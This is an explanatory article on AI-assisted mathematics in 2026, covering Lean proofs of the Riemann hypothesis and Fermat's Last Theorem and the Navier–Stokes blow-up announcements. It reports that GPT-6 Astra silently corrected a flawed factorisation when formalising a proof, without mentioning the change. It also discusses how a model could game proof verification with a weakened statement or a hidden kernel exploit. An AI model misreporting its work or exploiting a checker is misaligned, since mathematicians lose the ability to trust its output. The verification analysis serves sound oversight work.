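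Bloom suggests that people missed the solution because finding it required someone to spend serious time trying to disprove a conjecture that most experts believed, to expect number fields to help, and to know the relevant theory well. Gowers was relieved that the model had found a counterexample, because a proof would probably have needed a major new idea. He would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field. Bloom thinks the result shows that number theory has more to contribute to such problems than people suspected, but provides no powerful new geometric tools.

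### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof found with Claude, in the form of Lean code and a four-page note. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the code has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files and no comments. Alpöge chose not to publish a written version, which had run past 250,000 pages.

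Nobody could check this proof by reading it. The model could have gamed the check only with a formal statement easier than the real hypothesis or an exploit hidden in the code. Maier notes that some of the code skips checks that Lean normally makes before a proof reaches the kernel. This is legitimate, but a hidden exploit might do the same, so the kernels' results were especially important.

The formal statement came from Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it over a year earlier, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. It applies to every zero of the zeta function except −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also excludes 1 because the function is undefined there, although Lean assigns it a value. Volunteers also confirmed that the Mathlib files in Alpöge's archive were identical to the official ones.

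A proof of Robin's inequality provides a separate test of the statement in Mathlib. The inequality is that, for every whole number n above 5,040, the divisors of n add up to less than e^γ · n · log log n, where e^γ is about 1.781. For n = 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,878. Mathematicians already knew that this inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. According to Maier, volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalisation to get a formal proof of the inequality, and that proof passed Comparator. If the statement in Mathlib had been much too weak, it probably would not have implied the inequality.

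To rule out a hidden exploit, the Lean and Mathlib communities put the statement in a file that imports only Mathlib. Comparator and con-leche each confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same export, which several proof checkers then accepted, including con-leche and con-ron, the two with correctness proofs. An exploit would have had to work against all of these checkers.

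The communities' statement of 21 November lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that accepted the export, but Maier describes that run as unfinished the next morning. The difference hardly matters now, because Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the official kernel had accepted every file individually by 21 November.

The joint certificate covers only the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's code also contains four theorems on the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe, for example, how many primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. The checks on these theorems have gone nearly as far as those on the Riemann hypothesis result.

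| Check | Riemann hypothesis | Generalised hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Formal statement has the intended meaning | Lean and Mathlib communities certify it | Rubinstein explains the match, but there is no joint certificate |
| Code compiles and uses only the three standard axioms | Passed | Passed |
| Official kernel and nanoda accept the original proof | Passed | Passed |
| Comparator and six kernels accept a shortened proof | Passed | Passed |

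Luke Sernau released the shortened proof on 25 November with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original's length, which leaves far less room to hide an exploit. Rubinstein's computer cluster didn't allow Comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland used the sandbox and reached the same verdict. Readers should still check what "generalised" means here, because mathematicians often use the name for a much broader family of functions than these theorems cover.

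Nothing suggests that the result was copied, since nobody had a valid proof to copy. It also matters a great deal, because thousands of published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis. But mathematicians still understand too little of the argument to judge how original or useful its ideas are. Maier wrote in November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end.

Some of the proof's outline is known. The proof derives from Stepanov's method, which handles a version of the problem for curves over finite number systems. That method uses polynomials that are zero to a high order, as x⁵ is at x = 0. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of such polynomials. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating the method through a long chain of theta lifts, which turn highly symmetric functions of one kind into functions of another.

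Rubinstein has written a 265-page draft guide with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to 13 further hypotheses. The 22 November version proves none of the 13 outright. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) orders three recent results by how "digested" they are and puts Rubinstein's last.

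A proof that people can read isn't necessarily safer. Alessandro Masullo wrote a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis without AI, and the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted it on the day Alpöge released the code. Torres reports that another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to identify problems in it.

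### Fermat's Last Theorem

Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is nearly as long as the original Riemann proof, at 13 million lines, and rests on the same kind of evidence. But Andrew Wiles had completed a proof of the theorem in the 1990s, so Claude had published mathematics to follow. The formalisation shows that Claude can turn a very long human argument into code that Lean accepts, but not that it could have found the argument. Anthropic presented it as a formalisation and made no false claim of discovery. A proof checker would not have caught such a claim, because it doesn't test whether a theorem is new.

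The formal proof is still useful, because mathematicians no longer have to rely on the few experts who have followed the whole argument. Yet Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that the proof "hardly caused a stir" when it appeared in early September. A much more contentious announcement followed a week later.

### The Navier–Stokes announcements

The Navier–Stokes prize problem is whether a smooth fluid flow can break down in a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that it can, along with Lean code. Buckmaster and Alpöge had released related results hours earlier. In a Mastodon post, Tao (2026) called their work "a remarkable achievement" and explained that it establishes blow-up for several fluid equations under a smooth external force. Their work builds on an approach by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa,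 which repeatedly adds small, rapid ripples that the rest of the flow amplifies.

Buckmaster and Alpöge released their work far earlier than planned. They held back another result because its Lean verification hadn't finished. Computational Complexity observes that researchers are now using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing a proper explanation. This doesn't make the theorem less certain, but the first paper readers see may be a rough draft.

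The earlier work also makes OpenAI's contribution hard to assess. Checking a proof in Lean can't settle the dispute over whether the model had learned from Buckmaster and Alpöge's unpublished drafts. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations with no external force, again using AI heavily and including Lean code. Tao considers its general strategy clear but thinks the paper needs more work.

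A further problem with OpenAI's paper is that its Lean code doesn't follow the written proof. Bastounis and colleagues show how this can happen by giving GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the correct value is 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the result, although the written proof was still wrong.

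Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper bounds the size of a function and its derivatives using four additional derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound on a pressure term than the paper does, by a different argument. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and the theorem itself still holds because Lean checked a complete proof of it. But a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 should rely on the five-derivative version or check the four-derivative one separately.
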